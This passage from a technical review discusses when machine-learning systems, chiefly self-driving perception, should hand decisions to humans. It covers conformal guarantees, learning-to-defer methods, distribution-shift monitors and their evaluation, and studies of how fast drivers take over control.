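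Whether the condition holds depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Doku trained a model to predict film ratings and used the number of earlier ratings as its confidence score. For new users, about whom the model lacked data, leaving out the least certain 25% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For ratings made later than the training data, the typical error first fell from 1.027 to 1.021 as more predictions were left out, then rose to 1.035, so abstaining on a quarter of the cases was worse than never abstaining. Doku attributes this to changed tastes among users with long records.

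The count of earlier ratings resembles a count of similar training images, which may give a useful warning of rare fog. It would not help in a city that has just banned right turns on red, because the developer may have thousands of images labelled under the old rule. On the later film ratings, Doku had better results using disagreement among five models instead, and the typical error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small rise along the way. The evidence of failure comes mainly from this one collection of ratings. All the tests used recorded data, and none had a person take over the deferred cases.

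### Guarantees on the rate of missed handovers

A developer may want a guarantee, for instance that the system misses a handover on at most 1% of approaches to a stop sign. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, provides such a guarantee for any loss that has a fixed maximum and never rises as the system defers more. Missed handovers meet both conditions, but selective risk can rise with more deferral.

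With 999 labelled approaches, let *k*(*t*) be the number of missed handovers among them at confidence threshold *t*. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

(*k*(*t*) + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 0.01

so it allows at most nine. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next approach, which might itself be a missed handover. If that approach is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being a missed handover is at most 10 in 1,000. The guarantee needs no assumption about the model, and the confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. A poor score only makes the threshold more expensive. If the software errs on 5% of approaches and its score carries no information, it has to defer about 80% of them to reach the 1% target.

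The guarantee covers the average over all conditions. A fleet that meets fog on 2% of its approaches could satisfy it with missed handovers on 0.5% of clear approaches and 25% of foggy ones. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 approaches is equally likely, so the next one doesn't differ systematically from the labelled ones. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the same fleet moves to a city with fog on 10% of approaches, the rate of missed handovers rises to about 3% at the same threshold, three times the guaranteed maximum.

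The developer can reweight the labelled approaches, as described earlier for error rates. For the new city, each foggy approach counts five times and each clear one 0.92 times, and the developer raises the threshold until the weighted rate is back at 1%. Reweighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the chance of error under given conditions has not changed. But the weighted result is less stable, because only about 20 of the 999 labelled approaches were in fog.

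Online versions drop the assumption that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and adjust the threshold after every case. A simple form is

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (missed − 0.01)

where "missed" is 1 after a missed handover and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.05, a missed handover raises the threshold by 0.0495 and every other case lowers it by 0.0005. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the system defers every time and cannot miss another handover, so the threshold never gets above 1.05. It follows that the rate of missed handovers over 10,000 cases is at most about 1.2%, however the weather changes.

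This guarantee applies over the long run, and it may do little for a car driving in fog for the first time. Starting from 0.5, the threshold would reach 0.995 only after ten missed handovers in a row. The method also needs feedback on each missed handover, which a car doesn't get when it drives through a stop sign it never detected.

Adjusting a threshold can't fix a score that ranks cases wrongly. Doku divided the later film ratings into four blocks and, from the second block on, reset the threshold using data from the previous block. When the model abstained on 15% of cases, the average error was 1.032 with these adjustments and 1.028 without them.

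### Learning when the human does better

Neither a conformal guarantee nor a risk-coverage curve accounts for the human's errors. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, includes them in the training loss. Developers train two components together: a classifier that gives an answer, and a rejector that decides whether to use that answer or ask the human. The loss on each training example is 1 if the answer used is wrong and 0 otherwise.

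This cost jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it unsuitable for the usual training methods, since they improve a network in small steps. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) therefore replaced it with a smooth function. They gave the network an additional output for "defer" alongside its ordinary categories and used

training loss = −log *q*(correct category) − [human right] × log *q*(defer)

Here *q* is the softmax score of an output, and the bracket is 1 if the human answered this example correctly and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for the right answer, and the second rewards it for deferring on examples that the human gets right.

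With enough data and a flexible enough network, the scores for the best category and for deferral become proportional to the chances that the category and the human are right. For images on which the best category is right 95% of the time and the human 92%, the scores are 0.95/1.92 = 0.495 for that category and 0.92/1.92 = 0.479 for deferral, so the network answers. If the human is right 98% of the time, the scores become 0.480 and 0.495, and the network defers. This is the threshold rule above with a handover cost of zero. Soen and colleagues include a cost for each deferral.

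Training the two parts together can help a small classifier because the classifier can then concentrate on cases that the human handles badly. However, every training example needs the human's own answer as well as the correct one, since the bracket in the formula can't be computed without it. An ordinary collection of labelled street images doesn't include the human's answers. A carmaker would have to record whether drivers who suddenly received control in such fog noticed the sign. Answers from drivers looking at a still image in an office are a poor substitute.

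Joint training becomes harder with several helpers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses the direct extension of the formula, which adds a term for every helper who was right. An example that six of eight helpers get right then has seven times its usual weight in training. Such examples tend to be easy, so they pull training away from the doubtful cases, where the choice between machine and human matters most. Montreuil and colleagues instead use separate outputs to estimate the categories and each helper's chance of being right. They report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs stayed stable as the number of helpers grew.

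Developers can also leave a finished classifier unchanged and train only the rejector. Soen and colleagues study this approach because retraining a large model can be too expensive. It would probably also suit carmakers, who must retest a perception network after retraining it. The rejector still needs data on the human. Soen and colleagues note that simple rules based on the model's own scores can fail when the helper is a specialist or the data have shifted.

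### Humans whose reliability changes

Most of these methods treat the human's error rate for a given input as constant, but real error rates change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms in workshops. They misjudged 17.3% of the healthy cases early in the morning and 28.3% late in the morning. By the threshold rule, the error probability above which software defers such a case should therefore be 11 percentage points higher in the late morning, if nothing else has changed.

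Mou and colleagues made the decision to defer depend on time and on the human's recent record. Their network keeps information from one case to the next and receives the result of the human's most recently checked answer. They compared it with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores the order of cases. In the first test, the system sorted small photographs in sequences of 50 and could defer to a simulated person, whose accuracy followed the record of one of three real annotators from a public data set. Mou and colleagues also replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had given.

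| Annotator followed | Accuracy, ordinary method | Accuracy, with time and record | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

The replay is the study's best evidence because it reflects that real people find some pictures harder than others, whereas the simulated person's accuracy depended only on time. With 200 answers per annotator, the gains for the first two annotators were statistically distinguishable from zero, but the third's was not.

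The other two tests used only simulated people. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a study of trainee radiologists over a working week and exaggerated it so that differences between methods would show. The chance that the system ranked a random image with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for a general group of patients and from 0.774 to 0.806 for emergency patients. Because the fatigue was exaggerated, these figures don't indicate how much a hospital would gain. In a test on abusive posts, with three invented patterns of change, accuracy improved by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

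In the photograph test, most of the gain came from the typical time pattern the network learned in training. The system lost at most 0.36 points when all results of the human's answers were withheld. Those results mattered more when the human departed from the pattern, adding 0.58 points during a temporary drop of 15 percentage points in the first annotator's accuracy. But the system receives the human's results only on cases it defers. If it has stopped deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. In a car, such a check would mean an unnecessary handover. Mou and colleagues also say that their method needs validation with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use.

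### Humans who are busy

A human helper may also have other cases waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that answers questions and can send doubtful ones to a queue for experts. Each question in the queue makes later ones wait longer, so the cost of a deferral includes the delay it causes to others. Their rule is

defer when P(the model is wrong) > (expert fee + expected cost of the added delay) / cost of an error

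This is the earlier threshold with a human who never errs and a handover cost that grows with the queue.

In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The queue held at most eight questions, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one in each round. By their formulas, in the last round the model should defer a question if its chance of error exceeds 31% when the queue is empty, 65% when four questions are waiting, and 91% when seven are. When the queue is full, the model has to answer everything itself. With a threshold set for an empty queue, the model would therefore keep deferring questions when the queue is already too long.

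The system also has to learn how often the model is right at each confidence level, using only the questions that experts have finished reviewing. A few lucky answers can make a confidence level look reliable. If the system then stops deferring at that level, it gets no more reviews that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as reviews come in. The system therefore defers more at first, though less when the queue is long.

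They tested this on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions, using the share of 20 generated answers that agreed with each other as the confidence score. The score was almost useless on the medical questions, because even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A system that treated the score as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on those questions as the best version of their method. On the mathematics problems, the score was more informative, and treating it as that probability worked about as well as the basic version of their method.

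The queue in these experiments was simulated, and the simulated experts always gave the correct answer. The model fits remote assistance better than it fits a driver in the car, because only a stopped vehicle can wait in a queue. Remote assistants also make mistakes, and may make more when many cars in a foggy city ask for help at once. If a queue raises the handover cost in the stop-sign example from 10 to 30 and haste raises the human's error probability from 0.02 to 0.04, the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.07.

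## Can a limit on measured shift decide when to hand over?

The cost-based rule for deferral requires the probability that the machine is wrong about the sign ahead, which no sensor measures. But a car can measure how far its camera images differ from its training images. If accuracy falls as this difference grows, designers could set a limit on the difference and have the car hand over control whenever an image exceeds it. Sikar and Garcez, of City, University of London, proposed such a limit for brightness. In two further papers, their group measures distances between a classifier's outputs instead of its inputs.

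### A limit on brightness

Sikar and Garcez trained neural networks to steer a car around a track in a driving game, using the game's camera images. They treated the steering angle from a simple control program as the correct answer. To imitate a shift, they added the same number to every pixel value in saved images, trying every whole number from −120 to +120. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so a strong shift turns parts of the image plain white or black. The networks made 10,360,826 steering predictions across the 241 levels of shift.

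At +80 the predicted steering angles barely followed the correct ones, and at +120 they no longer did. Darkening the images had about the same effect. Sikar and Garcez judged from plots of the steering that the safe limit lay between 40 and 80 in either direction, and treated ±40 as safe.

On the road, nobody tells the car how many units brighter its images have become, so it needs a measurement. Sikar and Garcez preferred histogram intersection because it takes the least computation. A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness value in each colour. If *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the counts for value *x* in a training image and a new image, and *N* is the total count for one image, then

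overlap = Σₓ min(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)) / *N*

Suppose the training image has 50% dark, 30% medium and 20% bright pixels, and the new image has 20% dark, 30% medium and 50% bright. The smaller shares at each brightness level are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to an overlap of 0.70. Identical histograms have an overlap of 1.

To find a limit, Sikar and Garcez shifted one randomly chosen image and compared its histogram with the original's. At a shift of ±40, the histograms' overlap was about 0.40. They propose that the car compare its camera image with a random training image and hand control to a person if the overlap is 0.40 or less. They gave similar limits for two other measures, relative entropy and Bhattacharyya distance, which are 0 for identical histograms and grow with the difference.

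Their paper lists all three measures for 20 random pairs of frames, with the second frame of each pair shifted by different amounts. Applying the limits to these figures gives the following numbers of handovers.

| Measure | Hand over when it is | Unshifted (20 images) | Shifted by ±40 (40 images) | Shifted by ±80 (40 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram intersection | 0.40 or below | 0 | 15 | 40 |
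| Relative entropy | 0.60 or above | 0 | 17 | 40 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | above 0.30 | 0 | 22 | 40 |

Every image shifted by 80 leads to a handover and no unshifted image does, although with only 20 unshifted images, the true handover rate for such images could still be as high as 14%. But the limit on histogram intersection also triggers a handover for 15 of the 40 images shifted by 40. Sikar and Garcez call these images safe, so the handovers are false by their own standard. The other two measures produce even more false handovers.

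Whether the car hands over can depend on which training image it draws for the comparison. Sikar and Garcez derived the limit by comparing an image with itself, where the overlap starts at 1. Two different frames have an overlap of 0.61 to 0.92 before any shift, so a smaller shift is enough to reach 0.40. At +40, the overlap ranges from 0.29 to 0.72 across the 20 pairs. In ten of the pairs, a shift of 40 in one direction raises the overlap above its unshifted value, because it brings the second frame closer in brightness to the first.

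Moving the limit doesn't solve this. With a limit of 0.25, none of the images shifted by 40 would lead to a handover, but the car would also keep control for 12 of the 40 images shifted by 80.

A histogram also ignores where the pixels are, so turning an image upside down leaves the overlap at 1. If a stop sign fills 1% of the image and a branch hides it, the overlap changes by at most 0.01. The measure therefore suits changes that affect the whole image, such as glare or nightfall, but is nearly useless for detecting a hidden sign.

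### Distances between a classifier's outputs

In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) measured distances between outputs. A network that classifies handwritten digits produces ten softmax scores, one for each digit. For each digit, they averaged these scores over all the training images of that digit that the network classified correctly, and called the average the centroid. An output that puts nearly all of its score on the digit 3 lies close to the centroid for 3.

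They then looked for the wrong output nearest to each centroid, and made its distance the threshold for that digit:

threshold for digit *c* = smallest distance from any wrong output to the centroid of *c*

The system accepts an output if its distance is below the threshold and defers the rest. Sikar and colleagues expect the accepted outputs to be 100% accurate. In tests, few correct outputs would have been deferred. Only 4 of 9,838 correctly classified digits lay at or beyond the threshold, as did 4 of 9,873 correctly classified photographs in a second test with CIFAR-10. Neither test included perturbed images, so the figures don't show what would happen under a distribution shift.

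The thresholds failed even without a shift. For the digits 3, 4 and 9, at least one misclassified test image was closer to the centroid than any misclassified training image. For 9, the nearest misclassified training image was at a distance of 0.7179, and the nearest misclassified test image was at 0.6968.

This is a predictable weakness of a threshold that depends on one extreme example. The network made 105 errors on training images of a 9 and 29 on test images. If the two groups are alike, each of these 134 errors is equally likely to be the nearest, so there was a 22% chance that the nearest would be a test image. Over another 105 errors in operation, there would be a 50% chance of at least one falling below the training threshold. A threshold that allowed a small, stated share of errors would change much less when new data arrived.

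A more serious problem is that Sikar and colleagues measured each wrong output from the centroid of the correct digit. In operation the correct digit isn't available, so the system can only measure from the centroid of the digit it predicts. Suppose it classifies an 8 as a 3, with a score of 0.99 for 3 and 0.01 for 8, and each centroid has a score of about 1 for its own digit. The output is 1.40 from the centroid for 8 but only 0.014 from the centroid for 3. With thresholds of about 0.7, the system would accept the error.

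The ten training thresholds all lie between 0.685 and 0.725 because a wrong output must be at least about 0.71 from the true digit's centroid. An output is wrong only if another digit scores at least as high as the true one, and the closest such output to the centroid is a tie at 0.5 each, at a distance of √0.5. An output can be that far from the predicted digit's centroid only if its highest score is about 0.5 or less, so in operation the rule would defer no outputs with a confidence score above roughly 0.5.

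Sikar and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds. At a tenth of the original distances, the system would still accept more than 97% of the images of 0 and 1, but only 84% of the images of 8. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to experts in each field, who can weigh the efficiency of automated decisions against the need for slower human judgment.

The third paper, *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024), tries to show which digits a network is likely to confuse. This matters for risk because some confusions do more harm than others. The researchers combined the 10,000 test digits with copies altered by 12 types of perturbation, including fog and motion blur, each at 10 strengths, for a total of 1,210,000 images. They adjusted the strengths by trial and error until average accuracy fell steadily, from 97.61% at the weakest level to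 48.83% at the strongest.

For each pair of digits, they found the image of digit *y* whose output came nearest to the centroid of another digit *c*. They then took the reciprocal of its distance *D* and divided by the sum for all the other digits:

*L*(*y*, *c*) = (1 / *D*(*y*, *c*)) / Σₖ (1 / *D*(*y*, *k*)), with *k* running over the digits other than *y*

They call *L* the likelihood that the network misclassifies *y* as *c*. But *L* depends only on the nearest image, not on how many images the network gets wrong. The next table shows the difference with invented figures for the digit 7, using three other digits instead of all nine.

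| Wrong answer | Smallest distance | 1 / distance | *L* | Errors per 1,000 images of a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 57% | 1 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 50 | 29% | 40 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 25 | 14% | 5 |

One confident mistake makes 2 look like the digit the network is most likely to confuse with 7, although it confuses 7 with 9 forty times as often. The values of *L* for a digit also add up to 100% whether the network misclassifies 2% of that digit's images or half of them, so they can't be used as the error probability in a risk calculation.

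Something similar happened with the real digits. On the unperturbed test images, the network's most common error was to classify a 9 as a 7, but the matrix doesn't give that pair a high value. Sikar and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to the matrix being based on a much larger set of images. Counting the errors in the same 1,210,000 outputs would have given the frequencies directly.

None of the three papers tested whether a person would do better than the machine on the deferred cases, and none measured collisions. The driving study used images from recorded drives, so the networks' steering never moved the car.

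### Comparing groups of inputs

SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the problem of drawing an unsuitable training image by comparing whole groups of data. As *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes it, the system collects recent inputs in a buffer and computes how far their distribution lies from that of the training data. The distances use the empirical cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of values at or below each level. One well-known distance of this type, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, is the largest gap between the two functions:

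distance = max over *v* of |*F*_training(*v*) − *F*_recent(*v*)|

For example, if 10% of the training images but 55% of the last 200 camera images have an average brightness of 60 or less, the gap at 60 is 0.45, so the distance is at least 0.45. SafeML then resamples the data repeatedly to check whether the gap could be due to chance. If the distance is below a minimum threshold, the system accepts the model's decisions. If it is too large, an operator has to intervene.

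Aslansefat and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew. Other researchers have since applied SafeML to traffic signs, robots and drone inspection of wind turbine blades. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports that one version measures distances in a network's last layer, and that the German standard DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML as a way to quantify uncertainty.

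But a correlation between measured shift and accuracy doesn't determine where to set the threshold, and *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the method to quantum machine learning, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge. Filling a buffer with inputs also takes time. Like other estimates for a whole condition, the measured shift can't show whether the car has missed a particular sign.

Other work on driving has used shift similarly. Goyal, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, proposed detecting shift to estimate its effect on accuracy. Lohdefink (2020), in *Self Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, reported a strong rank correlation between a measure of mismatch and the quality of a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. The correlation holds only within a certain range of the measure, and the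 proposed threshold marks the end of that range. A developer can use a rank correlation to learn that fog is worse than rain for the model, but not whether either is bad enough to justify a handover.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All of these limits are based on the assumption that unfamiliar data lead to errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), by Guérin and colleagues, argues that unfamiliar inputs and inputs that produce wrong outputs are different sets. They also point out that "out of distribution", the usual term for unfamiliar data, has no clear definition, which makes monitors hard to compare.

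Suppose a car approaches 1,000 stop signs, with these invented results:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 880 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar image | 70 | 30 |

If a monitor identifies unfamiliar images perfectly and the car hands over for all 100 of them, 70 of the handovers are false. The car also misses a handover for each of the 20 errors on familiar images. Suppose a second monitor flags 60 images, which include only 35 of the 100 unfamiliar images but 40 of the 50 errors. It produces 20 false handovers and 10 missed ones. A benchmark that scores monitors on finding unfamiliar data would rank the first monitor higher, even though it produces more false and missed handovers.

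In experiments on standard image collections, Guérin and colleagues confirmed that the monitor that best detects unfamiliar data is not always the best at catching errors. They recommend scoring monitors on how well they catch wrong outputs instead, which requires no new data and often no change to the monitors. The same problem appeared in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), which tested monitors on five types of unfamiliar data. In their later survey, Ferreira and colleagues report that most of these monitors raised many false alarms and missed many errors when judged by whether the model failed, despite good results in the papers that proposed them.

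A monitor's ranking also depends on the type of shift. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for designing and testing monitors, compared them on handwritten digits under noise, higher contrast, inverted colours and rotation, and on a similar data set. The rankings from these tests had almost nothing in common. Tuning a monitor to detect one type of shift changed how well it detected the others, so a limit tuned on fog might do poorly in low sun.

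Part of the problem is that a distance between images takes no account of the model. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks may learn different features from the same training data, so one may cope with an unfamiliar image that defeats the other. Some monitors therefore measure distances in a network's hidden layers, where the numbers reflect what this particular network has learned. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

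distance² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that the layer produces for the new image, μ is their average for a category in the training data, and Σ describes how much each number usually varies and how they vary together. A deviation of 0.5 counts for much more in a number that normally varies by 0.1 than in one that normally varies by 2. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer to use, because different layers work best for different data.

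The best reply to the objection is that shift can give a warning when confidence doesn't. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* notes that modern networks can be wrong with 100% confidence. *Defensive Perception* (2023) cites earlier work showing that a shift need not lower a network's confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020), Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues therefore want a system to switch to a safe fallback when it detects unfamiliar data.

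Suppose that, in the example, confidence is low for 15 of the 20 errors on familiar images but only 5 of the 30 on unfamiliar ones. A car that used both confidence and the perfect detector of unfamiliar images would hand over for 45 of the 50 errors, but it would also make at least 70 false handovers.

The software is wrong on 30% of the unfamiliar images, so if the car can't tell which ones, the cost-based rule favours handing over all 100 whenever the threshold is below 0.30. The 70 false handovers would therefore be justified at the busy junction in fog, where the threshold was 0.09, but not at the farm crossing, where it was 0.52.

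A limit on shift can therefore be useful if developers first measure how often the model errs at each level of shift. Sikar and Garcez could have done this for brightness with the data they already had, by sorting their steering predictions by histogram overlap and counting the large errors at each level. If the error rate were 3% for overlaps between 0.4 and 0.6 and 12% for overlaps between 0.2 and 0.4, a maximum error rate of 9% would mean handing over below an overlap of 0.4, and a maximum of 2% would mean handing over below 0.6 or at an even higher overlap. Developers would have to repeat the count for each type of shift, because fog and darkness can produce the same overlap with very different error rates.

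Ferreira and colleagues consider input monitoring effective when the operational design domain is clear and the model reliably makes few errors within it. A limit on shift would then mark the edge of the conditions that developers have tested, and would not have to identify individual errors.

### How testers score monitors

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three scores for a monitor. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the performance the system loses because of the monitor. In the simplest version, every wrong output the system uses counts as one unit of hazard, and every correct output the monitor rejects counts as one unit of lost performance.

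The perfect detector of unfamiliar images in the example has a safety gain of 30/1,000 = 0.03, a residual hazard of 0.02 and an availability cost of 0.07. The first two add up to 0.05, the error rate without a monitor. The second monitor is better on all three scores, with 0.04, 0.01 and 0.02.

These scores depend on what the tester assumes will happen after a rejection. Counting all 30 rejected errors as a gain assumes the fallback never fails. If the driver would miss 10 of those 30 signs as well, the safety gain falls to 0.02. If the driver would also miss 10 of the 70 signs the software had right, the gain falls to 0.01. Guerin and colleagues' method at least requires testers to state their safety assumptions, so others can check whether those assumptions fit the system.

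*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also applied the three scores, to a driving monitor that uses fuzzy rules, which can be true to a degree. The paper stresses that unnecessary interventions make the perception system less available.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives figures for an aircraft that uses a camera to help it land. Without monitors, the residual hazard was 0.202, meaning about 20% of the images led to errors. The researchers combined three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft was within its operational design domain, another checked for unfamiliar data, and the third was meant to detect the model's errors. Together they rejected about half of the images that caused errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If each good image lost counts as one unit of that cost, the monitors rejected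 roughly three good images for every bad one.

The researchers then corrupted the images. The total hazard exceeded 0.202 for every type and strength of corruption. The monitor for unfamiliar data became very active, and under most corruptions it produced large safety gains and left little residual hazard. This supports the reply to Guérin and colleagues' objection, because the monitor reacted to shifted data that did cause more errors.

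### Monitors in a closed loop

The scores above treat each image separately, but a monitor in a moving vehicle has to act before an error leads to a crash. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested this in the CARLA simulator in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They trained driving models to imitate a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, then tested them on kinds of road the town didn't have, such as hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles.

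Their method trains several models on the same drives. Each model *k* assigns every possible path a log-likelihood, log *q*ₖ, which is high if the autopilot would probably have taken that path. If the models disagree about a path, the scene is probably unfamiliar:

uncertainty = variance over the models *k* of log *q*ₖ(path, given the scene)

The car also uses the models' scores to choose its path. Suppose three models score path A at −1, −2 and −9, and all score path B at −5. Path A has the higher average (−4 against −5), but its scores have a variance of 12.7, against 0 for path B. One version of the method chooses path A because it has the highest average. A more cautious version chooses path B because it has the highest worst score.

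The table shows the share of simulated trips that reached their destination without a collision or traffic offence.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several models, best average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several models, best worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The gains on unusual turns may be due to chance, since the standard errors there were 11 to 14 points. The gains were clearer on hills and roundabouts, but the best version still failed on more than half of its trips through roundabouts.

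Filos and colleagues also tested whether a car's uncertainty could have predicted a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement between models helped predict the crash, but the likelihood that a single model assigned to its own path did not. This is further evidence that a model's own confidence can fail to give a warning.

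They used the disagreement to decide when to ask for help. They proposed using validation data to choose a limit on the variance, so that the rate of missed handovers matches a target set in advance. Whenever the variance exceeded the limit, the system asked an expert for the right path, followed it and learned from it. With more of these demonstrations, more trips succeeded on the roads where the method had done worst. But the expert was the CARLA autopilot, a program that is always ready to drive. The test shows that disagreement can identify useful moments to ask for help, but not whether a human driver could provide that help in time.

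Ferreira and colleagues describe two other simulator tests. Stocco and colleagues ran the same driving scenarios with and without a monitor to count how often it prevented dangerous behaviour and how often it intervened unnecessarily. Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors for an aircraft that taxis by camera. In their tests, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the neural network would have steered it off.

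Ferreira and colleagues also cite a comparison by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed several safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

Cofer and colleagues' result also depended on the fallback, which was emergency braking in response to an alarm. This works well for an aircraft that is taxiing slowly, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it may not be safe for a car on a motorway. The usual alternative is to return control to the driver, which they warn can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction.

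## Can a driver take over in time?

A driver who is reading when the car issues a takeover request has to notice the request, look back at the road, work out what is happening, steer or brake, and then steady the car. Researchers separately record when the driver's gaze moves, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver first intervenes. The usual measure, takeover time, runs from the request to the first braking, steering or press of a button. If there is no request, it starts at the event that requires a response. Takeover time doesn't include steadying the car, so a driver can have a short takeover time and still crash.

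### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Much of the variation came from the situation. Mean times averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

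Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which separates the effect of one factor from the others.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Device held in the hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
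| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Request given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal are each based on five or fewer studies. The first row shows that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Takeover time therefore reflects drivers' willingness to act quickly as well as their ability, so a designer cannot treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed amount to subtract from the time available.

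These figures are group averages. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the pooled study, warn that individuals could take much longer, and that the crashes are among those outliers. The spread between people also tended to be widest where the mean was highest.

The best-known evidence that some drivers take over slowly comes from Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no hazard and no hurry. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, after reading a newspaper than after watching the system. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the simulated speed was 70 mph and individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about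 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Only five of the 129 pooled studies used real cars. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (de Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) adds that the experiments were typically short, with a median driving time of 36 minutes, and often included several takeovers. Participants had little chance to become drowsy, so drivers may take longer in real use than the average times suggest. The criticism is somewhat more credible because de Winter and Stanton had worked on such studies themselves.

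Takeover times from real cars are, if anything, shorter. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. But the drivers were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch the road. Neither set of figures measures how quickly an owner would take over after six months of watching films on the same commute.

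### Reaching the controls and driving well

The time a driver needs to get hands and feet into position varies little between situations. Liang and colleagues suggest that this movement is largely reflex, so they treat the first deliberate input as the start of the takeover. Studies usually identify that input by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

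Even a deliberate input is a poor predictor of how well the person will then drive. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner. In the studies it cites, however, greater awareness did not reliably lead to gentler braking, larger safety margins or better lane keeping, and mental stress made the outcome worse. A cabin camera can therefore confirm that a driver's eyes are open and hands are on the wheel, but not that the driver will brake and steer well.

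A quick takeover can even be a bad sign. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds before reaching the hazard, and in 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Drivers with little time tend to react quickly but drive poorly, partly because they overreact.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 systems, which the driver has to supervise constantly. They excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at junctions, leaving 6,206 takeovers. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, although the median lead was only 0.08 seconds.

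Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five seconds before. They estimated that half of these conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds and that about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

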